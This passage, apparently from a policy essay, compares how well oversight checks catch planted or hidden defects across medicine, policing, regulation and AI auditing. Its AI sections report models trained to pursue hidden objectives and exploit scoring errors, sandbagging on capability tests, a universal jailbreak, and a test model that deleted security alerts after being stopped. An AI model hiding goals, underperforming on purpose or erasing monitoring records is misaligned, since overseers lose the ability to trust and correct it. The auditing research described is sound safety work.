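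Some of the associations may also be circular. A European safety notice is a maker's announcement that it is correcting a device, and a recall is often the same kind of correction. Ren and colleagues appear to have counted reports and notices whether they came before or after the recall, so the high ratios for these features may partly reflect the same event appearing in two databases.

### Requiring trials, or letting clearances expire

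Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective evaluation or issue time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the device still had no public clinical data and no proof that it worked in practice. He said makers skip clinical studies because the FDA doesn't require them.

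The best argument for prospective evaluation is that software that does well on old data can meet different data in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system caught more cancers than the first human reader. The team then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that the data had shifted enough for the system to need a different threshold, which a purely retrospective study would have missed. A prospective check like this can be much less demanding than a randomised trial.

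Most trials are too small to reveal the rare faults that can lead to recalls. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that gave one. A fault that affects one scan in 10,000 has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 scans. A compulsory trial would show whether the software was accurate on typical patients, but it would probably prevent fewer recalls than the odds ratio of 2.8 suggests.

Expiring clearances would let makers gather evidence from ordinary use, which produces far more cases than a trial. But a five-year limit would come too late for the first-year recalls. The renewal could also become a paperwork check. If an official only confirmed that the maker had submitted a study, companies would have a reason to run the cheapest study that qualified, and many of those studies would be no better than the current lack of studies. A renewal would improve on the present system only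 if someone judged the evidence and could withdraw the device.

Software updates complicate both proposals. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 45% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had changed their software version. A maker could finish its study after five years and find that hospitals no longer used the version it had tested.

### A trial that counted the missed cancers

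A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening measured outcomes directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one.

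The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

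The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed narrowly. By that standard, the trial showed that interval cancers were not much more common with AI, but it did not establish whether they were less common. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledge the trial was too small to show superiority on this measure.

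The gain in cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but it has more than one possible explanation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, and finding them early could help those women a great deal. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers also raises the share of cancers that screening detects. If interval cancers had stayed at 93 and screening had found 76 more, that share would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. Results from later screening rounds should help separate these explanations.

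Despite this uncertainty, the trial provides much better evidence than the recall studies. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so differences in hospital, age or risk can't easily explain the result. The researchers also followed both the women screening had flagged and those it had cleared. Flagged women have further tests that show whether they have cancer, and many missed cancers become apparent within two years. The researchers could therefore estimate both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which nobody can do for the FDA's review of devices.

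The first women joined the trial in April 2021, and the full results appeared nearly five years later, in January 2026. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. The software was Transpara version 1.7. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version may well be better, but its effect on interval cancers is unknown. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes adopt AI.

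### How often searches under warrants find evidence

A search produces a result much faster than a cancer screening does. A 2009 legal review of search data found that searches under warrants usually recovered evidence more than 80% of the time. Searches that officers made without a warrant, on their own claim of probable cause, had much lower success rates, some as low as 12%. Individual officers ranged from almost never finding evidence to almost always finding it.

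Newer figures are scarce. De Figueiredo and colleagues know of only four empirical studies of warrant applications and review in the past 45 years. They are now calculating hit rates in Utah from the returns in the state's electronic warrant system.

Judges' refusals can explain very little of the gap between 80% and 12%. Suppose only 12% of the searches officers applied for would find evidence. Utah's judges refuse about 6% of first submissions. Even if every refused search would have failed, refusals would raise the hit rate only from 12% to about 13%. Nearly all of the gap must arise before a judge sees the application, or from differences between the kinds of search involved, such as a planned search of a suspect's home and a quick decision to search a car at the roadside.

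The selection effect is one explanation. Dripps argued in *More on Search Warrants, Good Faith, and Probable Cause* (1986) that police apply for warrants because they want evidence that courts will admit, and that getting a warrant is more burdensome than other ways of investigating, so they rarely apply without probable cause. If this is right, the warrant requirement may work well even when the judge barely reads the affidavit, because the burden of applying has already discouraged police from bringing weak cases.

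This is why a judge who reads hastily can still have a high hit rate. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applications would lead to evidence. A judge who signs all of them without reading has a hit rate of 80%, while one who reads carefully and refuses six that would have failed has a hit rate of 85%. Differences between officers could easily hide a gap of that size, so the hit rate mostly reflects the work of the police and is a poor measure of the judge's.

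An average can also hide a group of very weak warrants. If 90 searches each have an 88% chance of finding evidence and the other ten each have an 8% chance, the overall hit rate is 80%. A careful judge would want to stop those ten, but to detect them researchers would have to calculate separate hit rates for different kinds of warrant, such as those that judges approved in under a minute.

It is also unclear what hit rate the law expects. Kerr points out in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* that the US Supreme Court has declined to say how probable "probable cause" is. A hit rate of 60% might therefore reflect careless judges, or judges who correctly apply a low standard. A successful search also doesn't prove that the warrant was justified, since an officer with no good evidence can get lucky. And some searches almost always turn something up. For example, a phone company that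 receives a warrant for a customer's records will usually have records to hand over, whether or not they help solve a crime.

The 2009 review proposed that officers should have to show judges their past success rates when they claim probable cause. This would give judges information from outside the affidavit, which they rarely get, and expose officers who almost never find anything. But a busy judge might trust a good record and read even less of the affidavit, and officers could protect their rates by avoiding difficult but legitimate searches. The proposal would probably work best if judges used the rates only as a warning about officers with very poor records and reviewed everyone else's affidavits as carefully as before.

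### Why refused applications have no outcome

When a judge permanently refuses a warrant, the search normally doesn't happen, and nobody learns what it would have found. When the FDA keeps a device off the market, no American patients use it in ordinary care. The reviewer's decision determines which cases have a result, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Two courts with identical public records can therefore differ greatly in how well they review warrant applications.

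| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| Approved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved searches that found nothing | 200 | 200 |
| Refused | 60 | 60 |
| Refused searches that would have found nothing (unknown) | 55 | 12 |
| Share of all fruitless searches that the court stopped | 22% | 6% |

Both courts approve 94% of applications and have a hit rate of 80%. Court A's judges nearly always refuse the right cases, while Court B's could be refusing at random. The courts differ only in one row, which no outsider can fill in, and in the detection rate that follows from it. Better follow-up of approved searches would not help outsiders tell the courts apart.

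Researchers can sometimes work around this by comparing strict and lenient judges. Suppose two judges receive similar sets of 100 warrant applications. The lenient judge approves 98, and 80 of those searches find evidence. The strict judge approves 80, and 75 find evidence. The lenient judge's 18 extra warrants found evidence only five times (28%), so the strict judge was mostly stopping weak cases. If the extra warrants had found evidence as often as the rest, the strict judge's refusals would have been close to random.

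Utah's on-call rota looks suited to this method, except that some officers wait for a lenient judge. Researchers could reduce that problem by studying only urgent warrants, such as warrants to draw drunk drivers' blood, because officers can't put those off for a week.

A medical device that the FDA rejects may still be on sale in Europe, and its record there could show whether the rejection was right. But makers often change a device after a rejection, and countries differ in how they collect reports of problems. A sham application with a planted defect avoids these difficulties because the person who planted the defect already knows what the reviewer should decide.

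## Experiments with planted errors and randomised inspections

In 2008 investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, made up a medical device and asked three institutional review boards for permission to test it on people. These ethics boards decide whether a study's risks to its subjects are acceptable, and the investigators had designed the study to be unfit for approval. A planted-error test like this one measures the detection rate directly, by submitting a known defect and counting how often reviewers stop it.

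The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress that the team took its material from the internet, left parts of the study plan vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher.

One board, which ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies as the Colorado company Coast IRB, approved the study unanimously. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe", and the only change it asked for was a consent form in simpler language. The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and the board accepted this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. The board also never asked to see the animal studies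 that the plan mentioned. Coast said afterwards that it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system.

The other two boards sent back so many questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the animal test results, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. An employee of one board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest he had seen there.

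A score of two out of three is weak evidence about ethics boards in general. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 9% to 99%, and the investigators deliberately chose boards with lighter paperwork. The score counts the two boards that noticed the missing safety evidence. It would be zero for the forged CV or licence, which none of the three boards questioned. The two stricter boards may have seen no need to check the researcher's credentials once they had rejected the science. Even so, the test shows that a reviewer can judge an argument well and still accept a false document.

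The investigators also tested a purely procedural check. They registered an imaginary ethics board with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), then had their imaginary device company apply for an "assurance", a declaration researchers need before they can receive federal funding for studies on people. The application named the board as the company's reviewer, and HHS approved it. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten per employee per working day. Officials said they checked that applications were complete without verifying the contents, and that the assurance was not a meaningful protection against manipulation.

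Representatives of one of the boards that rejected the study told Kutz's team that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible. A check that verifies nothing can therefore weaken a later, effective review, because reviewers who don't know this may treat the first approval as evidence of credibility.

### Bogus appliances and sham implants

The same office tested Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, with 20 imaginary products from four imaginary manufacturers. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme approved 15, rejected two and had not responded to three when the investigation ended. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster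 and fly strips attached.

Most applications needed only the manufacturer's own figures. The results look very different for the four products that also required outside verification.

| | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's word was enough | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside verification required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Officials rejected two products, a ventilating fan because they could not find it in a trade association's register and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner also needed an outside laboratory's file number, but the investigators left that box blank. When officials asked about it, the investigators emailed back that the product met the standard, and the officials approved it without contacting a laboratory.

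These reviewers read the figures correctly, but the investigators had made them up to meet the programme's criteria, so checking the form against the criteria was bound to pass them. Officials said that probably nobody had read the alarm clock's description, because its energy figures were plausible and the automated system had not flagged it. They did ask about a dehumidifier described as 20% more efficient than any other on the list, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

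The agencies replied that they also relied on tests of products already in shops and on competitors who reported false claims. The investigation did not test these later controls, which sometimes work. For example, complaints from competitors had led to action over LG refrigerators. Because the investigation's products were imaginary and never reached shops, it can't show how many real but inefficient appliances the whole system would have let through. One of the investigators told Graham, in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, that they had begun with ordinary products and submitted odder ones as the early applications passed. The odder products made the failures more vivid, but a real cheat would submit an ordinary one.

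Journalists have run similar tests on notified bodies, the private companies that assess many medical devices in Europe. Manufacturers choose and pay these companies. In 2012 *The Daily Telegraph* and the *BMJ*, a medical journal, presented several of them with a file for an imaginary metal hip implant modelled on a banned product. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave provisional approval, and a representative of one said that they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'.

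The word "provisional" is important because the reporters never took the hip through a full assessment. According to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, a spokesman for SGS, a certifier whose Budapest office also featured in the story, said its technical review would have caught the problem. Hungarian officials investigated and found that the country's certifiers had issued no certificate, contract or even offer, because they had too little data about the device (Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*). The sting is therefore good evidence that some certifiers were eager for business, but weaker evidence about what their engineers would have done with the complete file.

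Jet Schouten, a Dutch television journalist, used an even less plausible implant. Women had written to her programme about severe pain from vaginal mesh, a plastic implant that supports the pelvic organs, but the Dutch government said it had received no complaints. In ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), she recalls that her team cut up a mandarin net bag, photographed it and presented it to certifiers as a new mesh. The certifiers saw no problem with selling it. CEBM, an evidence-based medicine centre at Oxford, dates the investigation to 2014 and says its director, Carl Heneghan, took part.

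The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* explains why the netting came close to approval. Schouten supplied a fake literature review and claimed that the netting was equivalent to meshes already on sale. As in 510(k) clearance, the claim of equivalence replaced evidence of safety. Like the hip reporters, Schouten did not get a final certificate. Lenzer's *Medical device industry* (2018) credits the test with inspiring the Implant Files, an international investigation of device safety.

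The stings may have had some effect on the system. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* says the scrutiny ministers promised after the fake hip reduced the number of notified bodies from 75 to 58 over several years. By February 2020, only 11 had qualified under a stricter new regulation.

A regulator could run the same kind of test on reviewers of frontier AI. It could give an auditor a company file in which a promised safety test is missing, or in which the test results contradict the conclusion, and see whether the auditor objects. This would be cheap and would not require anyone to build a dangerous model. But the regulator would need to include some files without defects. None of the tests by the GAO or journalists included any, so they can't be used to estimate a false refusal rate, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. If the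 true detection rate were 60%, the regulator would also need about 100 defective files to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

### Hidden flaws in AI models

AI researchers have planted defects in models as well as in paperwork. In an auditing exercise, one group trains a flaw into a model, and another investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, while hiding that it was doing so. Three teams, which had access to the model's internal workings and training data, found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

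The result suggests that auditors need deep access, but it is hard to generalise from four teams. The training data also contained documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit, so a team that searched the data could find something close to the answer. A company that produced a similar flaw by accident would have no such documents.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which investigators had to detect sandbagging. A model sandbags when it conceals an ability during a test, which can make a dangerous model appear safe. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three did not but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could mislead an investigator.

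The investigators spent 160 hours on the first round and classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three sound ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models further, they found the second sandbagging model but still classified only two of the five correctly. A score for detection alone would have hidden the false accusations, which matter because an overseer who wrongly blocks every sound model would soon lose the power to block any.

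More encouragingly, further training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Because this training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, it was an unreliable way to tell which ones were. But a developer that wants an accurate capability test can give every model the extra training beforehand, without knowing which are sandbagging. A procedural rule could require this step, and a reviewer could check that it was done without having to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been unusually easy to correct in this way.

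The study had only one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it could not estimate a detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent because human investigators were scarce. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

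The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the models. Its best tool, which used a second AI model to produce varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that worked only from outside. One of them lowered the success rate to 22.3% because it led models to report faults they did not have and gave the agent false leads. More access therefore does not guarantee a better audit, because the investigator also has to recognise misleading evidence.

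Success depended just as much on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The agent found the behaviour in an average of 51.3% of runs across tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor with a good record on one kind of planted flaw may therefore do badly on another. The agent was a small model from 2025, so a stronger one could well do better. However, stronger models may also be better at hiding things.

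These exercises come closest to what AI overseers need to know, but it is unclear whether they make flaws seem easier or harder to find than they really are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a narrow planted flaw may leave clearer traces than one that emerges gradually during ordinary training. But a model deliberately trained to deceive may be harder to catch than one that went wrong by accident. The investigators also have an advantage over real overseers, because every AuditBench model had a planted flaw and the agent knew it was looking for one. Someone who reviews a long series of sound models has much less reason to keep looking.

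### Why people miss rare defects

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his co-authors Horowitz and Kenner measured how often people miss rare items. They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did.

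Fleck and Mitroff challenged this result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people who see mostly empty images get used to pressing the "no" button and press it before they can stop themselves. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then used harder searches, more like airport screening, and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. Hasty button-pressing probably explains part of the effect in easy searches, but not all of it.

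Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether professionals miss more targets when targets are rare by slipping 50 mammograms with known cancers into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. The cancers were equally visible both times, so the difference probably came from how readily the radiologists called something suspicious. Wolfe's experiments support this explanation, because people raised fewer false alarms as well as missing more targets as targets became rare.

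An AI company that employs people to look through conversations or alerts for rare signs of misuse would overestimate how much they catch in ordinary work if it measured their detection rate in a training session full of bad examples. It could get a better figure by planting known examples in the normal queue, as airports do with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. The planted examples would also make bad cases less rare, which could itself improve detection. The evidence applies less clearly to a group that spends a week on one risk report, because Wolfe's volunteers looked at each image for seconds. Nobody knows whether rarity has the same effect on people who read arguments.

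### Auditors who no longer depend on the plant

Closer attention can't help if an auditor has a reason not to report what they see. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the regulator.

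The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The comparison group kept the old system. In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements (back-checking). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

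Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while back-checks put the true share at 59%. Auditors therefore caught at most about 12% of the factories over the limit. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing a passing number instead of measuring. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

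Pollution from factories in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, roughly enough to move a factory from the 58th percentile of pollution to the median. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations. This is unusually strong evidence that checking reports can improve outcomes. But the reform changed several things at once, so the trial can't separate their effects, and honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

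AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest. Illinois's new law forbids companies to tie an auditor's payment to the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. The Gujarat reform removed that reason too, by taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Back-checking is harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, whereas an engineer can put a probe in a chimney and get a number that nobody can reasonably dispute. A second team could still repeat a company's capability tests and compare the scores, which would catch false or careless reporting but not a poor choice of tests.

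The same researchers later tested whether the regulator should inspect more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate for a random group of Gujarat factories and had the regulator choose the targets of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already largely knew which factories were the worst and visited them more, so the random visits found fewer extreme violators. The researchers estimated that inspections would reduce pollution three times as much if officials could choose all their targets.

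### Random inspections in California

Workplace safety inspectors had better results. California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-injury industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) treated the programme as an experiment and compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

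Injuries fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, so a drop in reporting could explain the result. That seems unlikely, because inspectors also check whether employers keep proper injury records, which should if anything lead to more reports.

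A later study by the same three researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), found a similar effect in a federal programme. Each randomly allocated inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose where to inspect. This agrees with the evidence from Gujarat. Random selection is the best way to find out whether inspections work, but an agency that knows where the dangers are can usually prevent more harm by inspecting those places. A sensible compromise is to choose most targets by judgement and a minority at random.

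These inspections mainly checked compliance with safety rules, so they are evidence that such checks can be useful. But the inspectors visited the workplace and looked at the machines. They could also order changes and issue fines, which an official reading a safety plan in an office may not be able to do.

The size of the effect can't carry over to frontier AI. Researchers could detect a 9.4% fall in injuries because hundreds of workplaces had them every year, but AI catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. A regulator could still pick at random which of a company's promises to inspect in a given month, and count something more common than a catastrophe, such as safeguards that don't work as the company described. That would show whether inspections improve the safeguards, but people could still disagree about whether better safeguards prevent catastrophes.

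### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has as large a record of outcomes as any other procedural check. It has 19 items and three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, the team confirms points aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. The last pause includes a count of instruments and sponges.

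The surgical safety checklist became famous through its first large study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). The study followed about 3,700 patients before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist and about 4,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

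Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted its checklist. The rate of death within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

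| | Eight hospitals worldwide | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 215,700 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the checklist may have saved a useful number of lives there. But the data rule out a reduction close to the halving found in the first study.

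That halving probably overstates the checklist's effect. A before-and-after study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other improvements made at the same time, and staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching. Still, better designs have also found benefits. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so they could compare specialties already using it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

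Ontario also had less to gain, because its patients were already about half as likely to die as those in the first study. In that study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at hospitals in poorer countries but only from 0.9% to 0.6% in richer ones, where the change was not statistically significant. A checklist can prevent a death only if someone would otherwise have skipped a step that mattered, so a reminder about antibiotics achieves little where nearly every patient already gets them on time.

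Hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. Each of the eight original hospitals had a local team that trained staff and adapted the checklist. Researchers tracked six safety steps there, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals had to report their use of a checklist, but the province did not require standard training, and nobody systematically observed operations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, concluded in a commentary on the Ontario study that the checklist had probably failed because staff had not really used it.

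Leape's explanation is hard to test with Ontario's data, and a supporter of any procedure can say that it would have worked if people had followed it properly. But observers elsewhere have found the behaviour he suspected. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time. The teams did not carry out all 13 of its steps in any of the operations, and on average they carried out four.

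The same checklist can be an effective check in one hospital and only paperwork in another. It is most likely to reduce deaths where staff often skip important steps, where they understand the reason for each item, and where the nurse who reads the list aloud can make a surgeon stop. An order to report compliance does not guarantee any of these conditions and mainly gives staff a reason to tick the box.

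AI companies could benefit from a checklist before each release, for example to confirm that they are releasing the model they tested. The evidence from surgery makes this plausible for simple steps that busy people forget. It gives much less support for using a checklist to decide whether a model is safe, because the surgical checklist only reminds a team to do things already known to be useful, and many AI safety measures lack that kind of evidence. The surgical evidence also suggests that regulators should send someone to watch the steps, at least occasionally, because an inspector who saw only the Texas hospital's records would have concluded that compliance was perfect.

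## Disputes over whether AI companies followed their own safety frameworks

To check whether an AI company kept its promises, an outsider can compare two public documents, the company's safety framework and the system card for its latest model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this twice in 2026 and each time accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Both complaints were procedural reviews done without access to the models. Each identified a real gap between the documents, though OpenAI denies that it broke the law in either case.

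### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence of High capability but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

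OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists in a table each capability threshold, the associated risk and the required safeguards. It requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability. This clause concerns what a model with unintended aims might do inside OpenAI while staff use it, and a separate clause covers misuse by the public.

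OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company monitored what the model did. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that this monitoring worked only after the fact and would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which the company must explain why its protections are sufficient. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had skipped a step its own framework required.

OpenAI replied that the clause did not apply. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the model had not shown this ability.

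The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some support, since it is reasonable to interpret a safeguard in light of the risk listed beside it. A second table in the framework also calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy has High capability in any category. That requirement would be redundant for cybersecurity if every High model already needed the same safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, listed the misalignment safeguards as a requirement for High cyber models but added the word "probably". The plain text still favours the Midas Project's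 reading. The group also argues that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before it released the model. This argument is hard to rebut because SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The two readings differ in who has to prove what. An appendix to the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one way to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't act autonomously for long. That would have been difficult because, according to the system card, the company had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. On OpenAI's reading, it was enough that nobody had found clear evidence of autonomy. The company had taken the opposite approach to cyber capability, which it assumed was High because it couldn't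 prove otherwise.

OpenAI also decided which reading applied. Its framework gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a designee, although the board can reverse it. Gallagher sets out the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

### Whether the missing safeguards mattered

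Most of the evidence on how dangerous the gap was comes from the system card. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether the model could sabotage AI research when told to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor, and did better than human experts. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, as OpenAI's did. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

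In an OpenAI test that simulated a break-in, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The model was following instructions to attack, so the test isn't evidence that it would act against its developer. But the test shows why a company might want monitoring that can stop a model in time, as well as a record to read afterwards.

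Other results were more reassuring. The model solved none of the multi-stage cyberattack challenges in a test by the security lab Irregular, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo's sabotage tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide what it had done. The danger that the skipped safeguards addressed was therefore real but probably small for this model. OpenAI said it was speeding up its work on internal safeguards ahead of more capable systems.

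A check for missing items would also have passed the safeguards OpenAI did have, despite their weaknesses. The company had a monitor to block dangerous cyber requests, and had tested it and published the results. In a deliberately difficult set of prompts, the monitor caught 78% of those it should have caught. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to help with many kinds of forbidden request. It worked on 78% of requests when given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it also watches for suspicious accounts. Someone could reasonably disagree, but only by weighing the evidence. The Midas Project's complaint was about a different set of safeguards.

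### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under SB 53 and as a summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice. It covers risks from cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Preparedness Framework remained in force.

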